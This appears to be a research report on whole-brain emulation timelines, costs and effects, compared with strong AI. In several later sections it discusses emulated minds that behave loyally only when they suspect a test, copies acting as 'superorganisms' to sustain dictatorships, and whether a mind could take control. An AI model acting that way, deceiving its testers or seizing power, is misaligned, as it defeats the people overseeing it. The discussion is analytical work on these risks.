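Few people have published dates for a human emulation, and they don't all define emulation the same way. Forecasts for strong AI are far more common, and the predicted dates have become much earlier in recent years, so most people who compare the two expect strong AI first.

### Dates for a human emulation

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) gives the most explicit forecast, based on 100,000 simulated futures. In each one, emulation arrives once three things exist: affordable computing power, a way to scan a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Random draws determine when each arrives. For computing, the model draws a level of detail (usually near the 2008 roadmap's models of electrical currents throughout each neuron), a budget between $1 million and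 $1 billion, and a curve for the future price of computing. For scanning, it assumes that large-scale work starts at some point in the following 30 years and typically succeeds about a decade later. Neuroscience work starts at the same time, but how long it takes varies much more.

Among the model's futures that produced an emulation, half had one by 2064, a quarter by 2053 and three-quarters by 2080. In 20% of all the futures, computing never became cheap enough. When those are included, the date by which half of the futures had an emulation moves to about 2072. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, credit the 2064 date to the 2008 roadmap, but it comes from this later model.

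Sandberg warns that the result largely combines his own guesses and is sensitive to them. An earlier version used different data on computing prices and gave a date of 2059, but computing never became cheap enough in 51% of its futures. The economist Robin Hanson objected on the blog Overcoming Bias that Sandberg had assumed prices would soon stop falling. Computing was the last piece to arrive in 56% of the futures, and neuroscience in only 35%. A lack of data now limits brain models more than a lack of computing power does, so the dates may depend largely on the wrong obstacle.

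Schons gives earlier dates in Asimov Press, based on conversations with experts and on trends in the technology. An accurate, well-tested model of a fly or larval fish could exist in three to eight years, between 2029 and 2034. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these figures optimistic and says the mouse could easily take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50, at ten times the cost. The range for a human emulation therefore runs from the late 2040s almost to 2100. The human budget looks especially optimistic, because Schons estimates that the first map of a human brain alone would cost about $100 billion. The forecast is for a generic brain assembled from data on many individuals, not an upload of a particular person.

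Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, hopes to emulate a mouse within about two years. This looks very unlikely. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, reports that researchers expect a mouse wiring map to take another 10 to 15 years. Imaging the brain in two years would require 40 of the fastest electron microscopes running continuously, and would leave no time to record the animal's activity beforehand or trace its neurons afterwards. Eon might still announce a mouse emulation on schedule if it defined "emulation" as loosely as it defined "uploading" for the fly.

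Neuroscientists in general expect a much longer wait. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 312 of them, comprising 33 experts on the physical basis of memory and 279 people who had presented work at conferences on computational and systems neuroscience. The survey counted a copy as an emulation only if nobody could distinguish its behaviour from the original's. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that a human emulation would exist, and the median answers were 2075, 2125 and 2200.

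Fewer than 8% of the people invited replied, but the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasm for emulation probably had little effect on who answered. The dates are also imprecise, because respondents chose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. An answer of 2125 could mean anything from about 2110 to 2137.

| Forecast | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
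|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 model | No date | No date | 2064, if ever |
| Schons in Asimov Press, 2026 | Fly or fish, 2029 to 2034 | 2030s | Late 2040s |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024 survey | Worm, 2045 | 2065 | 2125 |

Forecasters disagree even about the smallest animals. Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or fish before 2035, while the median neuroscientist doesn't expect one of a worm until 2045. The gap may be partly because worms are unusually hard to record, since a crawling worm twists too much for software to follow its neurons. If nobody has accurately emulated a fly or fish by 2035, Schons's dates for mice and humans will look much too early.

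Many neuroscientists also doubt that a map of one brain would ever be enough to emulate it. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists to imagine having a perfectly preserved animal brain and plenty of recordings from other members of the species. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that an emulation built from these could, in theory, keep the animal's memories. With recordings from the same animal, the median estimate rose to 62%.

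Two other surveys are relevant, though neither gives dates. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later. On average, respondents gave a 62% chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive someone preserved by 2025, and 14 of the 22 expected it to be available before any method of repairing the body. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people in this field are likely to be optimistic about it, partly because some earn their living from it.

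In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts what kind of computer system would be the first to have subjective experience. The median estimates were 15% for a brain simulation and 50% for a machine-learning system. But the experts thought brain simulations were more likely to be capable of experience at all, with a median of 88% against 70% for machine-learning systems. The 15% estimate therefore mostly reflects how long they expect brain simulation to take.

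### Why most people expect strong AI first

AI forecasters usually write about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is close to strong AI as defined here. When Sarma and colleagues reviewed AGI forecasts in early 2026, prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power put AGI in the 2030s. Some leaders of AI companies expected it within one to four years. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. That was 13 years earlier than the median in a survey a year before, so it is a poor guide to what researchers would say now.

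More recent forecasts give earlier dates. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in a debate that Patel published the same month, giving a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

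Even Erdil's date of 2040 is earlier than the late 2040s, Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, and 35 years before 2075, when the median neuroscientist gives emulation a 10% chance. Erdil's forecast leaves a 50% chance that full automation comes after 2040, possibly long after, so emulation could still come first. But emulation would have to arrive early and AI late, and almost nobody who has given a date for emulation thinks it likely to arrive early.

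Caviola and Saad's respondents gave several reasons for this order. Machine-learning systems already exist and attract most of the investment, while large brain projects have disappointed their funders. AI engineers also have an easier problem, because they can try many designs and keep whatever works. A team copying a brain has to find out how that particular brain works, and may have to wait years for someone to invent a way of measuring it.

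The best argument that emulation could come first is that AI might stall. Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, builds on the work of the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, who estimated that the effective computing power behind AI would grow more than ten-billion-fold this decade, counting better chips and algorithms. Aschenbrenner argued that much of this growth can't be repeated, because companies can't keep multiplying their spending once a computing cluster costs $1 trillion, and they can specialise chips for AI only once. If this growth doesn't produce AGI by the early 2030s, he expects progress to slow sharply. Koene argues that AI would then need new ideas, which might have to come from the brain, so anyone who wants to hedge against a stall should work on emulation now.

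This is a reasonable argument for a hedge, but it doesn't make emulation likely to come first. A human emulation would probably still be decades away when the slowdown began, so AI would have to remain stuck for most of that time. Patel also now expects superintelligence sooner than earlier in 2026, when Patel would have put it at least most of a decade away.

### What AI could speed up

Progress in AI would also bring emulation closer. AI already does much of the neuron tracing, and better systems could finish the proofreading, fit models to recordings and design experiments. But Schons doubts that these gains would multiply across the whole process, which has dozens of steps that depend on one another. The slowest steps involve handling tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast they can go. Many also require skills that take years of laboratory practice to learn.

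Suppose a 20-year programme is half analysis and half laboratory work. If AI made the analysis instant, the programme would still take ten years.

Imaging a human brain would take an enormous amount of laboratory work. The brain would yield 1.2 million blocks if cut into one-millimetre cubes, and expansion microscopy needs about two days to embed and swell each block. Even 16,000 of the hypothetical fast light microscopes would need a year to image them all, and manufacturers currently make only a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. Robots could handle many blocks at once, but each gel would still take just as long to set.

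### How long emulation would take after strong AI

An informal memo from 2026 asks how soon emulation could follow if strong AI already existed. Its answer is about a year or more, reached in these steps:

1. AI takes over the work that needs no laboratory, so tracing and proofreading become almost free.
2. Researchers learn the rules by which neurons change over hours and days. They grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, preserve them at a chosen moment and measure their molecules. Measuring a neuron destroys it, so each one shows the result at a single moment. Each batch takes one to three months to mature.
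3. They emulate at least one mouse. If a team scanned a human brain and then discovered that it had failed to record an important molecule, it couldn't go back, because scanning destroys the brain. Even with a two-month cycle of building and testing, this stage adds several months.
4. They scan a human brain. Chemical preparation takes several weeks however much they spend, and the rest depends on how many microscopes they have.

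The neuron experiments, the mouse work and the human scan mostly have to happen in that order, so their times add up. The total is about six months if everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment. The memo gives more than a year as a more realistic estimate.

The argument depends heavily on AI not finding a much faster way to scan. Methods that work on living brains are far too coarse to show synapses. Functional MRI resolves about 100 micrometres, and two-photon microscopes resolve about one micrometre but reach only a millimetre deep. These limits make a strong case against the possibility of quickly scanning a living brain, but a weaker one against a faster way of scanning a dead brain.

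The one-year figure rests on shakier assumptions. The first step requires superintelligent AI, which is far better than people at research. AI that only matched good scientists would need longer. Nobody knows how many neuron measurements the second step would take. The memo's cost estimate is roughly $100 million for a million measurements and $5 billion to $10 billion for 100 million. Testing could also be slow. A copy might behave normally for a week and then drift from the original over a year. If it ran at only a few times human speed, the researchers would need months to detect the drift.

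Apart from a scanning breakthrough, nearly every surprise would lengthen the delay between strong AI and a human emulation. A year is therefore closer to a minimum than a best guess, and several years seems more plausible. Even that would be very fast by neuroscientists' standards. If Patel is right about 2030 and emulation takes another five years, a human emulation would exist in 2035, 90 years before the survey's median date. Many respondents probably assumed that science would continue at its usual pace, whereas strong AI could arrive first and bring emulation forward by decades.

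### What more money would change

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 counting related work in neuroscience, hardware and software. The memo puts funding specifically for emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. $25 million shared among 500 people would be $50,000 each, less than a researcher and a laboratory cost, so general neuroscience budgets must pay for much of the work.

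More money would probably make a large difference to emulating small animals. Schons thinks about $100 million could pay for the fly or fish stage. The combined wiring and activity data from a single larval zebrafish has cost more than $10 million since 2019, though later datasets should be much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues think start-ups and focused research organisations, which are set up to build a particular tool or dataset, may suit this work better than academic laboratories.

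Money is less likely to put emulation ahead of strong AI. According to the memo, everything the field does before strong AI arrives would shorten the wait for emulation afterwards by only half a month if strong AI is three years away, or three months if it is 20 years away. The reasoning is that AI would quickly redo most of the intellectual work. These numbers are guesses, and they assume that the neuron experiments would be the slowest step. If scanning were slower, a stock of suitable microscopes and a well-tested chemical procedure could save much more time. The memo also says that spending hundreds of billions of dollars, as companies do on AI, would bring emulation forward substantially, but its author doubts anyone will spend so much before strong AI exists.

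### What a halt to AI would change

A long halt to AI development could let emulation come first, and one of the reasons Caviola and Saad collected was that it would take a coordinated moratorium. How long the halt would have to last depends on when it began. Suppose it has a constant rate h of collapsing. The chance that it lasts for a time T is then

P = e^(−hT)

If governments stopped AI before it reached human level, emulation would need at least 20 more years, even on Schons's optimistic dates. To have an even chance of lasting 20 years, the halt could have at most about a 3.5% risk of collapsing each year. A halt with that risk would last 29 years on average. A pause of two or three years would be too short for emulation to arrive before strong AI.

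If strong AI already existed and governments only stopped it from advancing further, the AI could help build the emulation. Emulation could no longer come before strong AI, but it could still arrive before superintelligence. In the memo's example, the halt lasts 12 months on average and the emulation takes 12 months to build, so the halt would outlast the work with probability e^(−1), or 37%. If the work took three years instead, the chance would fall to 5%. By the memo's estimate, spending $100 million in advance would shorten the work by about 0.3 months, which would raise the 37% by less than one percentage point.

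A halt to AI development could also slow emulation. Researchers depend on AI to trace neurons, and running one human emulation would take tens of thousands of AI chips. A ban on large computing clusters would block such an emulation unless the law made an exception.

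## How a finished human emulation could become strong AI

If it could form lasting memories, a working emulation of a human brain would be strong AI as soon as it ran, because it could learn and do roughly what a person can. A single emulation would matter about as much as one new employee, but it could matter much more because its owners could copy, pause, speed up and edit it like other software.

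### Copying and pausing

Raising and training a person takes two or three decades. An emulation would need training only once, and every later copy would start with the same skills. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) analyzes how this would affect wages.

A lender might offer to pay for the hardware to run a copy of an emulated contract lawyer, because the copy could repay the loan from its wages. The copy would have her skills and memories but would have to find its own job. The lawyer might agree if she thought the copy's life would be worth living, and the copy could then make the same choice. As the copies multiplied, wages for contract lawyers would fall to the lowest amount that any such emulation would accept. A few willing lawyers would be enough, because those who refused wouldn't multiply, and a large share of all contract lawyers could eventually be copies of one woman.

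*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) extends this to a whole economy. In its scenario, once companies have scanned about 1,000 people and found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. The economy doubles every few weeks, and biological humans can no longer earn wages. The scenario assumes that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human level when emulations arrive. If strong AI comes first, as most forecasters now expect, emulations will enter an economy that already has artificial workers.

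Restarting emulations from a saved state would make each copy more productive. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes saving an emulation's state when it is rested and alert. For each short task, its owner would start a fresh copy from that state and delete it afterwards. No copy would ever work tired or bored, but whatever it learned would be lost. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Hanson calls these short-lived copies "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work and to cut costs by a factor of two or three.

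Many people would refuse to live like this, but employers would need only a few who didn't mind. Hanson expects emulations to see a spur's end as something they choose not to remember, rather than as a death. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. The survey didn't cover deleting one copy while another carries on.

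### Running faster

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, treats a sped-up emulation as the simplest example of a mind that surpasses people by thinking faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a passage from his book *Superintelligence* in which an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed would equal about four and a half years of thought.

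Current hardware could run an emulation at a few times human speed at most. This would still be useful because an emulation running five times faster could do five years of reading and writing in one. Its laboratory experiments and its conversations with ordinary people would not go any faster. Hanson assumes that running costs rise in proportion to speed, up to about a million times human speed. Reaching that speed would require hardware very different from today's chips.

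Extra copies are only a partial substitute for speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact online. Someone who thinks ten times faster finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, cites Amdahl's law, a formula for how much faster a program runs on many processors. It applies equally well to a project shared among copies:

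speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Here f is the fraction of the work that the copies can divide and n is the number of copies. If they can divide 90% of a project, 1,000 copies finish it about ten times faster than one copy would, and a million are barely faster than 1,000. Copies of one person also tend to think alike, which Hanson considers a disadvantage in creative work.

### Editing and selecting

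An emulation that was only copied and sped up could do more work than a person, but it would have no ideas that a person couldn't have. To go further, its owners would have to change how it thinks.

Shulman suggests doing this by trial and error. Researchers would teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, or alter their software to mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. They would test the copies, use the best one as the template for the next round and delete the others. Most alterations would probably leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. If each round raised output by 5% and the gains compounded, 14 rounds would nearly double it. Sotala adds that extra processing power might act like a larger working memory, letting a mind consider more things at once.

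Hanson doubts that editing would go very far. Brains are complex and poorly understood, so engineers might enlarge or shrink particular regions but couldn't usefully reorganise the whole. This is a general weakness of the emulation route, because improving a brain probably requires understanding how thought works, even though copying one may not.

A post on the Extropy mailing list, *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, predicts that emulations would mostly become faster and more numerous, and would gain intelligence slowly. A single mind would then be unlikely to take control, though the post makes a possible exception for large groups of copies that act together.

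### Groups of copies

Shulman calls a group of emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. It could delete and replace workers freely, so it would outcompete emulations that wanted to survive. It could also staff an entire police force or army with copies of one trusted person, replacing each copy before its loyalties could change. Shulman thinks such copies could help rival countries enforce a treaty, because inspectors copied from both sides could work together. They could also sustain a permanent dictatorship.

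Identical copies might not be so united. Hanson expects them to trust one another more than identical twins do, but in 1994 he also thought that some families of copies might fight constantly. The copies' experiences would diverge from the moment of copying, and two copies who remember the same husband may not want to share him. Shulman's superorganism avoids this problem only by keeping its members' lives short.

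### Whether human values would survive

Participants at the Foresight Institute workshop hoped that software based on a human brain would be aligned with human aims. Developers of other AI systems have to train values into them and then check whether the training worked. An emulation would start with a person's values, so copying it could produce a capable workforce that already cared about people.

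But human values include those of cruel and power-hungry people, and copying would multiply whatever faults the original had. Decent people could also change once emulated. They normally live among others who can hold them to account, and nobody has ever had a million copies or known that an employer could delete them at any time. Shulman describes a war in which striking first would destroy the enemy and the attacker would lose 90% of its own population. Most people would find this unthinkable, but a superorganism made up of copies of ordinary, humane people might accept it, because it could replace its losses from saved copies.

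Copying a brain could alter the person's character. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an informal 2026 memo on emulation timelines, notes that changing one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects how people think, and that common antidepressants alter how they process emotions. By contrast, people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. A slightly inaccurate emulation might therefore talk normally even though its temper or judgement had changed. The memo warns that such an emulation could be "effectively drunk or insane".

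Deliberate edits add another risk. Sotala imagines an emulation that ends its grief by making itself believe its dead friends are alive, and then no longer wants to be cured. Competition could force such changes on everyone, since companies that refused a profitable but risky edit might go out of business. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom considers a future in which people connect parts of different uploaded minds, and calls the outcome highly undesirable. Hanson is less worried. He thinks emulations might lose some interest in art, sex or parenting, but expects the most deeply rooted features of the mind, including those that support social life, to last longest.

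### Testing and choosing the people to copy

Testing is the best reply to these objections. Shulman proposes putting copies through staged situations and watching their software directly. Unlike a human employee, a copy could start each test from the same saved state, with no memory of the earlier ones. If a copy would betray its employer in one of every 1,000 situations, testers running 3,000 independent trials would have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

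However, the trials would have to resemble the situations that matter, and nobody could safely stage a real chance to seize power. Hanson expects emulations in unusual situations to suspect they are in a simulation and to behave especially loyally. This might keep them honest outside the laboratory too, but only while they couldn't tell a simulation from the real world. Inspecting the software would be of limited help, because researchers could read every synapse and still not know which ones made the person kind.

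Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, focus on choosing the right person to emulate. They want a volunteer aged 21 to 65 who dislikes conflict, values the welfare of others and has little interest in power, and they would exclude the project's staff and their families. Candidates would go through a long training period, as astronauts do, so that the selectors could get to know them and the candidates could change their minds.

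Careful selection might work for the first emulation, but employers could choose differently later. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), asks why they wouldn't mostly copy humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Such obedient workers wouldn't necessarily be safe, because they would also obey a bad employer.

Resetting copies before their values drift also has a drawback, because a copy that is reset every morning can't build on the previous day's work. The inherited-values argument is therefore strongest for unedited copies that run only briefly, come from someone many people know well, and do the kind of work that person did in life. It gets weaker as owners run the copies for longer or edit them more heavily, and those steps are the most likely to take the copies beyond human ability.

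### What an hour of thought would cost

The 2026 memo's central estimate is that an emulation needs 20,000 H100 chips, which rent for about $2 an hour each:

20,000 × $2 = $40,000 per hour

The same machine could run the emulation up to about five times faster at no extra cost. But keeping every synapse, instead of deleting the weakest, would take 40,000 to 60,000 chips.

| Worker | Cost per hour of thought |
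|---|---|
| Emulation on 20,000 chips, at human speed | $40,000 |
| Emulation on 20,000 chips, five times faster | $8,000 |
| Emulation with every synapse kept, at human speed | $80,000 to $120,000 |
| Senior office worker | $200 |

At these prices, Hanson's population explosion wouldn't start, because a copied lawyer has to earn more than her hardware costs and would fall short by a factor of 40 to 200. There also wouldn't be enough chips. The memo uses a forecast that the world would have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 emulations if the chips were used for nothing else. A million copies would need 500 times as many. Shulman's experiments would be expensive too, since testing 1,000 altered copies for 100 hours each would cost $800 million even at the lowest rate in the table.

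Emulated workers could still become competitive as computing gets cheaper. If the cost halved every two years, an emulation running at human speed would match the $200 wage in about 15 years. But cheaper chips would also make AI cheaper, and it already costs far less than emulation. In the memo's example, a language model writes a 2,000-word document, which takes about 3,000 tokens, or fragments of words. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, the document would cost 3 to 9 cents, and still less than $10 if the model first wrote 100 times as much reasoning. An emulation that needed three hours of thought would cost between $24,000 and $120,000.

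This comparison is fair only if the AI can write the document as well as the person could. If strong AI came first, it probably could by the time a human emulation existed.

### Compressed emulations

Engineers might make emulations cheaper through distillation, training a smaller neural network to reproduce what a larger system does. At Carlsmith's estimate for matching the brain's abilities, about 15 H100s would be enough. They would cost $30 an hour, well below the office worker's wage. If distillation reached that level, Hanson's economic argument would apply again.

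Nobody knows whether it could, because Carlsmith didn't estimate what it takes to copy a particular person. How much training the small network needs depends on what it can learn from. If engineers can divide the brain into regions and train on the spikes in each one, the full emulation would quickly supply plenty of data. If they can use only the person's outward behaviour, each hour would give them far less information.

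The memo's guess is that distillation could capture a person's next few seconds of behaviour at reasonable cost. It is much less certain that distillation could capture how someone's beliefs and memories develop over years. To learn that, the network might need examples that last for years. One year of a person's experience, run at five times human speed, would take ten weeks and cost about $70 million, and training might need many such years. An emulated person would also have to live through all of them, which might be cruel.

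A distilled copy might also lose the main reason for trusting an emulation. If engineers trained it only to match outputs, it would be a simulation, not an emulation. It could act kindly in every situation it had seen and quite differently in a new one. It would still have to compete with AI systems without the parts of a brain that manage breathing and balance.

### Work that needs a particular human

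An emulation would therefore have to offer something that a cheaper AI couldn't. One suggestion is that researchers could study it as an example of human values while designing other systems. The memo's objection is that researchers can already interview living people, and that language models have learned a great deal about human morality from human writing. A single brain might also be unrepresentative, and each additional brain would require another destructive scan.

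Emulations would be more useful for studying the brain. Schons argues in Asimov Press that they would be as realistic as a living brain and as easy to change as a computer model. Researchers could alter one type of receptor, run the same moment again and see what changed, which is impossible in a living patient. They would need only a few emulations, so the price would matter less. They would also need the emulated person's consent.

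Some people might want a human in a position of trust, such as a judge or an inspector. Living people with AI assistants could fill most of these roles for far less money than emulations could. An emulation would have an advantage only if the job required a particular person who was dead or had to be in several places at once.

Mind uploading for its own sake is the one use of emulation that has no substitute. Someone who hopes to survive death, or to speak to a dead parent again, won't accept a cheaper AI that does the same work. Pausing the emulation would make this more affordable, because it needs no processors while stored. Running one for an hour a week would cost about $2 million a year.

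## How partial knowledge of the brain could change AI earlier

A learning rule discovered in mice could be used in an AI system decades before anyone emulates a human brain. Some supporters of emulation want this to happen. In Asimov Press, Schons describes emulation partly as a way to find evolution's computational solutions so that engineers can use them elsewhere. Koene wants researchers to study how different brain regions combine their algorithms, because the combination may achieve things that no single algorithm could, however much computing power it had. Others fear this transfer because it could make AI more capable without making it safer.

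A second route is to train an AI system to predict recordings of brain activity, in the hope that it will pick up some of the brain's strengths. This requires neither a wiring map nor a learning rule.

### The case against emulation research

An informal essay from 2026 argues that emulation research does more harm than good unless it succeeds almost completely. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A faithful human emulation would be very valuable, because it would be a powerful mind with human values.
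2. Nobody can get there in one leap. Researchers will first produce partial emulations, such as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron or a working piece of cortex.
3. Some partial emulations will contain what makes human brains capable without what makes people humane.
4. AI developers will build the useful parts into their own systems.
5. More capable AI makes human extinction more likely.

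On this view, solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be harmful, and most projects that make progress will end up in that range.

The author considers three ways around this problem and rejects them. A secret project might hide its partial results, but probably not for the many years it would need. Researchers could leave out long-term learning, the part most useful to AI, but the copy would then behave correctly for perhaps a minute, and the author doubts it would be more useful than a language model. They could also use machine learning to fill in whatever they can't measure, as Lappalainen's team did for fly vision. The author objects that training a system to be useful is much easier than training it to be human, so each gap filled this way would make the copy more capable but less like a person.

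The argument depends most on the third premise. Suppose a team worked out how a mouse's cortex learns. Another team could then build a far larger version and train it like any other AI, but it would lack the inborn social drives that depend on other parts of the brain. The author, who admits to being far from an expert in neuroscience, expects the result to be powerful and dangerous.

An AI safety researcher who broadly agrees with the essay replied that it lumps together very different kinds of work. A connectome of a whole mouse brain would add little to what neuroscientists can already learn about the cortex from tens of thousands of papers and the MICrONS map, and it would not reveal the cortex's learning rule. It would reveal much more about the few thousand small groups of neurons behind inborn drives. Researchers currently work out about ten of these groups a year, and at that rate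 the rest would take centuries.

This is a good defence of mapping, but not of the experiments that measure the rules for how synapses change. An emulation needs those rules too, and those experiments are the most likely to teach AI engineers something new.

Another commenter pointed out that AI companies are already improving their systems quickly without help from brains. The author replied that if an emulation would have abilities that AI lacks, a partial emulation could give AI some of them. If it wouldn't, there is little reason to build one as a safer rival to AI.

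The dilemma is hard to escape, but how much it matters depends on timing. Even Schons doesn't expect a mouse emulation before the 2030s. If strong AI arrives around 2030, as Patel expects, developers will have built it without most of the secrets the author wants to protect. The argument is stronger during a long halt to AI, when emulation has its best chance of coming first. Emulation research could then keep producing the kind of AI methods that the halt was meant to prevent.

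### What AI has taken from neuroscience so far

The essay's author thinks few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, and explains this by saying that neuroscience hasn't got very far yet. The 2026 memo on emulation timelines includes a rough count. It sorts 20 major advances in neural networks by how much they owed to neuroscience:

| Influence of neuroscience | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
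| Strong | 2 | The idea of an artificial neural network (1958); convolutional networks, which recognise images (1989) |
| Weak | 5 | Temporal-difference learning, which learns from rewards (1988); attention, which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input (2014) |
| None | 13 | Backpropagation, the standard training method (1986); transformers, the design behind language models (2017); training on human feedback (2022) |

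Even convolutional networks are only loosely based on the brain. They search for the same small pattern in every part of an image, much as cells across the visual cortex do. But they do this by forcing many connections to have identical strengths, and real synapses have no known way to do that.

Temporal-difference learning came from psychology and mathematics. A program that uses it predicts future reward, then corrects itself when its prediction changes. In 1997, nearly a decade after Richard Sutton developed the algorithm, neuroscientists reported that dopamine neurons follow a similar pattern, so in this case AI helped explain the brain.

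Of the 13 advances on the list since 2011, two were weakly influenced by neuroscience and none strongly. One author sorted them with a lot of help from an AI model, and someone else might move a few entries. The list also counts only ideas, but brain mapping has given AI engineers software too. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* reports that its team developed TensorStore, a program for managing enormous datasets that machine-learning engineers now use widely.

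The record is strong evidence that AI can advance without neuroscience, but weaker evidence about how useful a working model of the cortex would be, because nobody has ever had one. Some investors are betting that it would be very useful. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company that hopes to use ideas from the brain to build AI that needs much less power than language models. One of its neuroscientists has spoken of looking for the brain's "core algorithm". The $500 million equals roughly 20 years of funding for brain emulation at the current rate.

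### How much emulation research would hasten AI

The memo's author estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before strong AI exists would bring strong AI forward by about a day. The calculation multiplies two fractions:

time saved = neuroscience's share of AI progress × (money spent ÷ yearly spending on relevant neuroscience) × 1 year

The central values are 3% and 7%:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

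| Estimate | Neuroscience's share of AI progress | $100 million as a share of yearly spending | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 5% | 0.2 days |
| Central | 3% | 7% | 0.8 days |
| High | 10% | 10% | 4 days |

The calculation assumes that the world spends $1 billion to $2 billion a year on neuroscience relevant to computation. Another part of the calculation uses $2 billion to $4 billion, which would halve the time saved.

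The 3% is an informed guess. From the list of advances, the author puts neuroscience's share at 20% over the whole history of the field, about 5% over the past 15 years and close to zero over the past five. A comparison of budgets suggests 2% or less, assuming AI companies would have moved more money into neuroscience if it were more useful. To allow for a breakthrough, the author also supposes a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years. That averages one year per decade, or 10%, though the author's single most likely value is zero.

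These inputs are uncertain, but the total would have to be wrong by a factor of 100 for $100 million to save even three months. A bigger problem is that the calculation treats a dollar of emulation research as equal to a dollar of any other relevant neuroscience, but the essay's main claim is that emulation research is unusually dangerous and that most of the danger comes late, once the models start to work.

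The two positions are therefore more compatible than they look. Schons estimates that $100 million would pay for an emulation of a fly or a larval fish, which is unlikely to contain much that AI still needs. At the memo's rate, $10 billion would bring strong AI forward by about 11 weeks, and that rate could rise as researchers got closer to a working mammal brain. The next $100 million would probably do almost no harm by speeding up AI, but a large project close to success might do more.

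### A programme for borrowing parts of the brain

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues look for safety benefits that don't depend on a finished emulation. They mention a workshop that rated emulation as potentially the most useful contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety, but also the least feasible. Detailed brain simulation is only one of the eight proposals they assess. Others include training AI on brain data, working out what goals the brain's learning serves, and using neuroscientists' methods to inspect AI systems.

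One recommendation is that engineers try to copy only the brain's useful properties, such as the ability to cooperate or to recognise things in unfamiliar conditions, and leave out aggression and prejudice.

Vision is a well-developed example of how partial knowledge of the brain could improve AI. Someone can make a neural network mistake a cat for a lorry by changing the image so slightly that a person barely notices, which produces what engineers call an adversarial example. People are much harder to fool in this way, so a network trained to respond as a brain does might be too.

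### How the training works

The same method can serve two purposes. Neuroscientists use it to build a model that predicts a brain's activity, while AI engineers use it to improve a network that already does something else. In the second case, the training typically reduces a combined error:

total error = error on the task + λ × mismatch with the brain recordings

The number λ sets how much the brain data counts.

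A prominent example of the first kind is a model of the mouse visual cortex, published in *Nature* in 2025. Researchers recorded neurons while mice watched videos, then trained a network to predict the responses. The Debrief's *The “Holy Grail” of Neuroscience* reports that the network accurately predicted responses to new images and videos. The researchers call the model a "digital twin", but in this report's terms it is a simulation, not an emulation.

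With people, researchers mostly rely on functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow caused by brain activity. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, started with networks that had already learned from 960 hours of recorded speech. They then trained them further on brain data:

1. The network received ten seconds of a story from a radio programme. The clip had to be that long because blood flow lags several seconds behind the neurons.
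2. A scanner had recorded three volunteers listening to the same story. Moussa and Toneva used the readings from about 30,000 points in areas that handle hearing and language.
3. The network predicted each reading, and the training reduced the squared differences between the predictions and the recordings. It changed only a small set of added values, equal to less than 1% of the network's size.
4. To test the result, they used people and a story that had played no part in the training. For each point in a new person's brain, they fitted a simple formula that converts the network's internal activity into a predicted reading, then compared its predictions with further recordings.

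The original networks needed a lot of data from each new person to fit those formulas. After the brain training, they could make equally good predictions with a fifth as much. Their match with brain activity improved by up to 50%.

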